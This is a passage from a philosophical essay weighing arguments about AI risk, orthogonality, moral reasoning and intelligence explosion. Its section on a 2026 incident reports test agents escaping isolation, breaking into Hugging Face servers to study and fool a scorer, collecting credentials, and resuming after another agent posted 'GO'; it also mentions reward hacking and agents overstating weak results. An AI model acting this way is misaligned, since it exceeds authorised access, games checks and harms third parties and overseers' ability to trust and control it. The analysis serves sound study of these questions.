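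The replies do not apply if the critic says that the missing property limits what a machine can do. Searle can't easily say this, because he admitted that a program might match all our outward behaviour. Other critics can, and each version of the claim leads to a different prediction.

| What the machine lacks | What it would therefore be unable to do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
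| Consciousness | Plan, or anticipate other minds, as well as people do | Long projects against opponents who adapt |
| Life | Keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change | How it responds when the expected route is closed |
| A body | Act skilfully in the physical world | Robots that have had as much practice as people |
| Care | Notice what matters without being told | Unfamiliar work with no clear brief |

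Prefixing words with "z" doesn't help with any of these predictions, because a machine that can't plan can't z-plan either. The prediction about life bears most directly on the shared-means premise, because a machine that gave up at the first obstacle would have no use for survival or resources. An incident in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence about this prediction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

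In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a specified weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another, but many found ways to communicate and get online, and hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

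Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and the working text the agents had produced before acting. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Häggström's prefix can be added to words such as "believed" and "wanted" here, as in other such reports. Similarly, The Decoder puts "motives" in quotation marks when it reports METR's call for investigations into the motives behind such incidents.

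Early accounts, such as Fortune's (2026) in late July, said that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test. Fortune quoted an employee of the company who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the August investigation, however, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden text for any of the tasks. But the agents expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of effort couldn't have improved their results.

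Many of the agents had been given an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the target programs can't be broken through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI says one cause of what happened was that the agents had no safe way to give up.

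Searle's argument allows for two kinds of killer machine, one that a conscious person has programmed to kill and one that acts on its own desires. The Hugging Face attack, which harmed a company but killed no one, fits neither description. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and under their instructions only the specified weakness would count. The reported events can also be explained without assuming that the agents had conscious desires. Their objective, a passing score, came from the evaluation and from training that had rewarded high scores. OpenAI's staff were responsible for the accident, as a defender of Searle could point out, but they had not programmed the agents to cause the harm.

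A borrowed objective was also enough to make the agents persist. When the legitimate route was closed, they tried others over several days, like Romeo and unlike the filings. This counts against the prediction that a lifeless thing will drop its goal when circumstances change, at least for goals of this kind and over this length of time.

OpenAI describes some agents that strayed further from their assignment, and stopped working on their own task to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That is close to what the shared-means premise predicts. But OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together, so it may depend on how these models were trained rather than being something any goal would produce.

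Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Some ended their runs early so that the others could learn about the scorer. Unlike Jonas's organisms, these agents didn't put their own existence first, although many had little to lose because they expected to fail anyway.

The evidence has gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

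We can learn much less about superintelligence from the incident. The agents were good at breaking into computers, as the test required, but they got in one another's way and spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Participation fell sharply once many of the runs ended. OpenAI says that its existing monitoring of agents' working text, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found afterwards that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Bostrom's argument concerns a machine that keeps its final goal in all circumstances, and a tendency that varies this much with the instructions is poor evidence of such a goal.

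A few agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left the message board instead of joining in. Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

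## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

The few agents that called the attack on Hugging Face unethical were judging whether to carry it out, while the rest worked on how to do it. Kant and Hegel both held that reason does both. If intelligence also includes judging whether a goal is worth pursuing, a superintelligent machine should be far better at that than we are, and might reject a disastrous goal even if its builders had chosen it carelessly. The independence premise, that high ability can go together with almost any final goal, would then be false.

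### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's paperclip machine has one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It is much better than people at engineering and strategy, so it turns the whole Earth into paperclips, including the people who built it. It may know that they only wanted enough for the office, but that knowledge can change its plans only if it affects how many paperclips the machine can make.

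Many people feel that a very intelligent being couldn't have a stupid goal. Bostrom warns against judging from human minds, which he thinks form a small cluster among the possible ones. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, because it would have evolved, whereas a machine needn't care about any of these.

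Bostrom's main argument depends on defining intelligence only as skill at finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future as other people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. But the man could be excellent at getting what he prefers, for instance by finding a dentist who works on Tuesdays and charges less for treatment without an anaesthetic, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

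According to Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), popular debate about superintelligence follows the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions". Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom draws support from Hume but argues that his own premise could hold even if Hume were wrong. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want, just as a smoker may be moved by the thought that she should quit and still smoke. It might also be highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

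These arguments support only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people infer from this that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair against anyone who does. The four-premise argument has to rely on its misdirection premise to show that hostile AI is likely.

### Reason as a judge of ends

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant compares a doctor who wants to cure a man with a poisoner who wants to kill him. The instructions each follows are equally good if they achieve his purpose. Kant calls such instructions rules of skill. He thought we can also use reason to test whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. A man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and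 he wouldn't get his loan. Kant concludes that the man must not make the promise, whatever he wants.

Hegel agreed that reason judges ends, though he doubted that Kant's test could judge them. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820, § 15), he argues that a person who picks among the desires he finds in himself isn't free, because he has taken those desires as given. To be free, he would have to work out which of them belong in a life he can justify to the people he shares it with. The paperclip machine also takes its goal as given. It has plenty of what Hegel calls understanding but no reason in his sense, so a Hegelian would hesitate to call it highly intelligent.

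So far, the disagreement could be only about what to call the ability to judge goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls it wisdom: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." A Kantian would call it reason. The choice of name doesn't change how well the machine can produce paperclips. The objection is relevant to the danger only if a machine can't become skilled at achieving goals without also becoming able to judge them.

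*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes close to claiming this. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they completely separate intelligence from values, whereas what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. For example, a crow that lives by a car park learns about traffic and dropped chips but not about car insurance. This suggests that learning needs some value to direct it. But the paperclip machine does have a value, making paperclips, and even a value that narrow could direct a great deal of learning, because many sciences are relevant to making things out of metal.

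### Two senses of one word

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the objection a more exact form. They reconstruct the argument for danger with two premises and think that each is true in its own sense of "intelligence":

1. Machines with superhuman *general* intelligence are a realistic prospect, and people could not control them.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.

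General intelligence is the human kind of intelligence, but at a higher level across virtually all domains. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. If these are different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use the same word for different things.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks false. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to find it pointless and stop, and a machine that exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it evaluates only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason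 about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off.

They regard this ability to step outside a task as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligent Go program. Defenders of the argument expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but apparently not to think that winning by better play is more honourable or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it should have the first kind of thought and not the second.

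Their example of the general doesn't support their argument, however. She gives up a battle to win the war, so her change of plan still serves a goal she started with. She could be brilliant at this and never ask whether her country should be fighting. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine with the goal of winning has a reason to consider the off switch. The attack on Hugging Face is a modest real example, because most of the agents that took part widened the frame to improve their score without questioning that goal.

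Müller and Cannon concede much of this in their conclusion. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage, perhaps cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that general superintelligence would be the cause.

### What a machine would judge its goal by

Häggström also answers the question about AlphaGo+++, arguing that a machine can consider a thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "more games won" to the Go machine, it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and the machine's intelligence would lead it to reject the claim.

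This answer depends on the machine having no other standard of what is better. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two options by the paperclips it expects from each, and keeps its goal if

$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] > E[U \mid \text{adopt } V]$$

Here *U* is the number of paperclips, *V* is the new goal, and *E*[*U* | …] is the number of paperclips the machine expects after each choice. The machine uses *U* to compare both choices, including the choice to adopt *V*. If keeping the old goal leads to a trillion paperclips and switching leads to the few thousand that national park offices need, the machine keeps the old goal.

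A paperclip machine will change its goal if doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger machine, devoted to ecosystems, that captures the paperclip machine and can read its code. The captor promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the captive adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive therefore changes its goal. Bostrom describes less dramatic cases, such as an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it to keep a deal.

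The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that, by some more fundamental standard, ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that could do this would have had a different goal from the start, something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a simple, stable final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

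People can judge their own goals, as Lindenfors had in mind, and one reason is that they care about many things at once. A banker who values money, her children and her reputation can judge her pursuit of money by what it does to the other two. A machine with a single goal has nothing else to judge it by. Leonard Dung, in an article on whether superintelligence must be moral, suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as eating and breathing, which we don't revise either, though hunger strikers do override the drive to eat.

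That makes the paperclip machine coherent but also a poor model of the machines of 2026. A language model learns from text about nearly everything people have cared about, and some agents built on such models raised moral objections during the attack. A more able successor might reflect on its goals much as people do, though this might not improve them.

### From knowing what is right to doing it

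History offers some evidence about whether intelligence improves people's goals. In a blog summary of his article, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, and names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are clearer exceptions, since both were Nobel laureates in physics who publicly backed Hitler as early as 1924. So people can have both great ability and terrible goals. Aaronson's observation suggests that they rarely do, but intelligence may not be the reason. Many leading scientists were Jewish or had close Jewish colleagues, which was reason enough to oppose the Nazis.

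The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, machines would usually become sensitive to morality in the process of becoming highly intelligent, even if an immoral superintelligence remained possible.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and correctly answer every question about what it ought to do, without wanting to do it.

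Häggström thinks intelligence would guarantee good behaviour only if three contested claims were all true. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

| Claim | What it means | What could happen if only this claim were false |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Some moral truths hold whatever anyone's goals are | The machine has nothing to discover |
| Moral cognitivism | Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn those truths | The truths exist, but the machine misses them |
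| Moral internalism | Any such agent that knows them must act on them | The machine knows that it is doing wrong and carries on |

Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what moral claims are and whether they can be true, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower.

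He also argues that internalism is less reassuring than it sounds. Its opponents point to amoralists, people who could teach a course in ethics but feel no pull to behave well. Internalists usually accept that such people exist, but say that an amoralist doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, because a sincere judgement would motivate her. On this view, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, that would show only that it hadn't meant what it said. Internalism is reassuring only if one can show that enough intelligence produces sincere moral judgements as well as correct moral statements.

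The way engineers train machines gives some support to Dung's side. Reinforcement learning makes a program good at raising whatever score its developers chose, whether or not it is worth raising. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets, and never finished the race. Dung leaves open whether training on any score at all could produce the range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. Today's language models don't settle this, because they first learn from enormously varied text and only later from narrower scores.

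Even if all three claims were true, what is morally right might be bad for humans. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A machine that acted on this would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other galaxies.

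Hegel had noticed a gap of this kind in Kant's test (*Philosophy of Right*, § 135). Theft contradicts itself only if we already assume that there should be property, and a world without property, or even without human beings, contains no contradiction. A machine that checked its goals only for contradictions would therefore not rule out human extinction. Kant also held that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means, which rules out making them into paperclips. But Hegel would ask how a test of consistency alone could lead the machine to that principle.

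### Hui and Lee on machines that correct themselves

For Kant, reason has to give itself the law, so a machine that merely checked its goals against a test its builders supplied would not be judging them in his sense. In *Kant Machine* (2026), Yuk Hui, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, asks what this leaves for machines to do. According to 421's *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguishes three kinds of machine. Cartesian machines follow rules that programmers fix in advance, as symbolic AI did. Humean machines learn probabilities from data. Kantian machines would combine a structure of their own with experience, and would be open and creative.

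Hui relies on what Kant called reflective judgement. Someone who finds a painting beautiful judges in this way, because she has no rule for beauty and has to start from the painting. By contrast, a customs officer who looks up the duty on a bottle of wine applies a rule she already has. Hui links reflective judgement to recursion, in which a process uses its own earlier results.

In *The Thinking Machine*, Lee (2026) objects that Hui moves too easily from feedback to learning and from learning to reflection. Operations can be recursive in quite different ways. A mathematician can define the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3. A thermostat's feedback, a neural network's training and a language model's text generation also build on earlier results. None of these operations includes asking whether its own standard is the right one.

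Lee bases his main argument on Kant's example of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat. It turns by itself once someone has wound it up, but nobody would call it free. Kant thought a being moved by its own thoughts would be no freer if earlier causes had fixed those thoughts. Lee applies this to machines that correct themselves. However often a machine checks its output against a criterion and revises that output, the criterion still comes from outside. This is true even if the criterion is Kant's own moral test, because a machine that runs the test as a program hasn't given itself the moral law.

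Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, a notice about an interview with him, reports Hui's view that machines by definition cannot have moral autonomy in Kant's sense. 421 interprets him differently, describing the self-regulating machine as autonomous. If the notice is right, Hui and Lee disagree mainly about whether recursion should be called reflection, and much less about whether machines can govern themselves.

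Lee's argument may rule out self-government for people as well as machines. Parents and teachers supply the first standards a child judges by, and if a standard from outside permanently rules out self-government, it is hard to see how the child ever achieves it. Kant could answer that the moral law belongs to the child's own reason and that she only has to become aware of it. A Hegelian could say that people make inherited standards their own by arguing about them and sometimes changing them, and that this does not exclude a machine that does the same.

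Lee does identify a practical obstacle. What a model reads in a conversation affects its replies but normally doesn't change its weights. So if a user convinced a model that its goal was wrong, the model would probably begin its next conversation with the old goal.

### Whether a questioning machine would be safer

If Lee is right that no machine can give itself a law, a very able machine could keep pursuing its goal when there is no longer any good reason to, as a turnspit keeps turning after the meat has burnt. The paperclip maximiser, for example, can change everything it does except its goal. Proving that machines can't question their goals would therefore give no reason to think them safer. It would rule out one way a misdirected machine might stop, and it would strengthen the independence premise.

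A machine that can question its goals might drop good ones as well as bad ones. Oxford University Press's article argues that a machine can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and feelings, and that only a rational agent can understand this. But a rational agent that came to understand the universe better than we do might find a higher purpose in it, or a God to whom we are irrelevant, and reluctantly set us aside. People who had tried to build a friendly machine could then end up worse off than if they hadn't tried.

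Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Häggström a way to picture the possibilities. As a machine reflects, its goal may change until it reaches one that further reflection doesn't alter. If the independence premise is true, almost any goal can be stable in this way, while on the Tall Order only one can. There could also be a moderate number of stable goals, in which case builders would have to find out which were good for people and give the machine a starting goal close enough to one of those.

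For now, the choice between a machine that can question its goals and one that can't depends on how far the builders trust themselves to choose those goals. A soldier who can't question orders will shoot prisoners if told to. One who can question them may refuse, but he may also refuse to cease fire. The misdirection premise is that builders may well give a machine the wrong goal, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to prefer a machine that could object.

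## Whether surroundings and culture limit self-improvement

Builders who discover that they have given a machine the wrong goal need time to correct it. They might have very little if machines that design better machines set off what Good called an intelligence explosion. Several critics reply that ability depends on a whole situation, including a body, tools, teachers and institutions, so a machine that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by everything else.

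### How an explosion would work

Suppose a machine takes twelve months to design a successor that works twice as fast. The pace of later improvements depends on how much harder each design is than the one before.

| Each new design is | Months for successive designs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Speed shoots up within 24 months |
| Twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Speed doubles every year |
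| Three times as hard | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … | Progress gets slower and slower |

If the designs get no harder, the first five take a little over 23 months and produce a machine 32 times as fast as the original. However long the series continues, the total never exceeds 24 months, so in theory the speed becomes infinite, though in practice some physical limit would prevent this.

Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that this doesn't follow, because improvements may become harder to find or the machines may run short of something they need. They also separate three ideas that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself, as when engineers use computers to design computers. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress speeds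 up without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power. An explosion, in their strict sense, means ability becomes infinite in a finite time. All three rows of the table contain a feedback loop, but progress speeds up only in the first.

### Chollet's octopus and feral children

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks every intelligence is specialised. Human intelligence is suited to being human, for example, and he doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days on the ocean floor.

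A brain also needs the right upbringing. Chollet says children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence and can't acquire language when they return. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never saw writing. In his view, most of what people can do today lies outside their brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science.

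Chollet adds that if intelligence were the deciding factor, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that defeat everyone else and gain exceptional power, but mostly they don't. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (Boaz Barak, 2017) mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked in minor clerical jobs. Chollet concludes that civilisation as a whole may create a superhuman AI, but that this AI, like any individual human, could not build something greater than itself.

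### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who had written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet supports his claim about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of those problems, and that it is full of patterns. He uses a coin that may be biased. An old rule for predicting the next toss is

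$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

where *M* is the number of heads so far and *N* the number of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two-thirds. A rival rule that always says 73% does well with only one kind of coin, whereas this rule adapts to any fixed bias. A person is more general again, because she would also notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. In a world without patterns none of them would beat guessing, but nobody lives in such a world. Human intelligence is general enough to work on the Moon, which an octopus's isn't, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than we are.

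Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain the feral children. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, because children have always had light and there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without it. Children have nearly always had other people too. So feral children show what a human brain needs, and a designed mind might need something else. His evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without the human games that people learn from. It played against itself for three days and surpassed every human player.

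AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture when it can check its own results. The program could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won. Nobody can find out by self-play whether a new drug is safe or whether a research question is worth asking.

Yudkowsky only hints at a better reply when he asks whether an AI couldn't "eat the Internet". If most human ability lies in books and software, a machine can take in far more of it than a person can, and language models already do. Chollet's premise may therefore be true and still count against his conclusion. He could answer that much of culture isn't text. A machine that has read every surgical textbook still has no operating theatre, no nurses and no permission to operate, and would have to obtain these or be given them.

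Yudkowsky answers Chollet's point about high IQs by comparing humans with chimpanzees. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can. This is a good answer, though the comparison also gives Chollet some support, because humans existed for nearly 200,000 years before any of them built a rocket. They needed a long accumulation of culture as well as a better brain.

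Chollet's remaining argument is that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. He says this is why science advances at a steady pace even though it uses its own results. Yudkowsky thinks intelligent agents find ways round such obstacles, and points out that the world economy has kept growing exponentially rather than being halted by a shortage of a resource such as wheat. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, their progress might be fifty times faster.

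The world economy is weaker evidence than he suggests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The growth came partly from adding researchers, so it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. But machines that do research could be different from earlier inventions, because a company could add researchers by running more copies of them, if it had enough computers.

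In the blog post *Quickies*, Aaronson answers Chollet's point about IQ by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He credits the essay with "some valuable critiques" but complains that nothing in it comes close to showing an impossibility, which in computer science requires a proof. He finds Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted human-level AI by 2029. That seems fair, because Chollet gives reasons to expect obstacles but doesn't estimate their size, which determines whether they stop self-improvement or only slow it.

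### Kelly on thinking without experiments

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objects to putting intelligence on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that machines could still become smarter than people. Playing centre field in baseball requires running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every professional centre fielder is better at all of these than the post's writer, and is therefore a better centre fielder. A machine could overtake people in the same way, one skill at a time, with no single moment when it became smarter than us.

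Kelly could still appeal to his claim that no design can be the best at everything, so a general machine will do worse than specialised ones at their own tasks. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, and it could use the specialised machines as tools, the way an accountant uses a calculator.

His stronger objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds up progress. If physicists were a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider, he says, they would learn nothing new. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published. Someone has to do experiments, and these can go no faster than the cells' metabolism allows. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out.

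This argument is convincing about biology but less so about AI research, where experiments run on computers and nothing has to grow. The experiments still take time and money, because researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI improving exponentially. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, though they are based mostly on software tasks, and companies rapidly increased their spending to achieve this.

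Kelly doesn't claim to have proved anything. He says he could be wrong, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero.

### Must one model a mind to match it?

Chollet and Kelly expect machines to surpass people in many ways. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that any machine will ever match human intelligence as a whole. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give a mathematical argument:

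1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. No mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can equal human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system that takes in energy from outside, whose parts and boundaries change, and whose behaviour depends on context. The weather is an example. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast does the weather.

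Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely most on a property called non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90. Her typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, so she loses roughly 5% a round, and the average over all players is a poor predictor of her own results.

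A neural network that does well on past examples will do well on new ones only if they resemble the old ones, but conversations and societies keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that good results in training do not guarantee good performance in the open world.

They are right that there is no guarantee, but people don't have one either, and the gamble shows that a player can do well without predicting the outcome. Suppose another player stakes only a quarter of her money each time. If she wins once and then loses once, she goes from $100 to $112.50 and then to $101.25. She can't predict any round, yet she gains, while everyone who stakes everything tends towards ruin. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much less tractable than this gamble because nobody knows the odds, but that means the machine's human competitors don't know them either.

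In a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) illustrates this objection with hurricanes. If coping with a hurricane requires a fully adequate model, people can't cope. If flawed approximations are enough, they may be enough for machines too, and the best approximations people have are already computer models. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point about driving. A self-driving car can outperform human drivers by having fewer serious accidents, without mathematically provable safety. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith discuss the kinds of mathematics that people know, but haven't shown that no other kind could do better.

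The second step of their argument is more plausible if it is about copying a particular brain. They estimate that simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require specifying the state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. But Simon distinguishes predicting where an actual hurricane will land from producing something that behaves like a hurricane. An AI only needs human-level ability, and it needn't share any actual person's history.

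Landgrebe and Smith also reply that even a perfect simulation of one brain couldn't predict its open environment, but the brain can't predict it either. They say that the brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. Because they are also strict materialists, they accept that a physical system can act well in a world that no one can model. They would need to show that a computer can't do the same, and the difficulty of modelling brains and societies doesn't show that.

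Landgrebe and Smith also examine the test scores cited as evidence of general ability. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leaked answers raise a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't establish their impossibility claim, but they predict that machines will fail on problems that nobody has used in training.

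### Machines that work on AI

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

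The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed lines of research much like the authors' own. But their papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half the money for model calls unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews, which identified many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it went much the same way.

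Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work, and the researchers plan to test newer models. Still, the agents wrote working code for questions whose answers weren't online, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. But they lacked a sense of when a result is good enough to publish and when to start again. People usually learn this from supervisors, colleagues and rejections, as Chollet would expect, but it is less clear that a machine would have to learn it that way.

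AI companies report faster progress, but they rely on their own figures. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing most of the company's code. The reported share differs between The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, but it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing the models doesn't mention this.

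When a machine writes most of the code, research can still speed up much less than coding does. The Next Web reports that the bottleneck at Anthropic is now the people who review the code. If writing and reviewing code each take half of a project's time, writing the code ten times faster makes the whole project less than twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop as a whole is strong enough to sustain itself. They use elasticities, which say by what percentage an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

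$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

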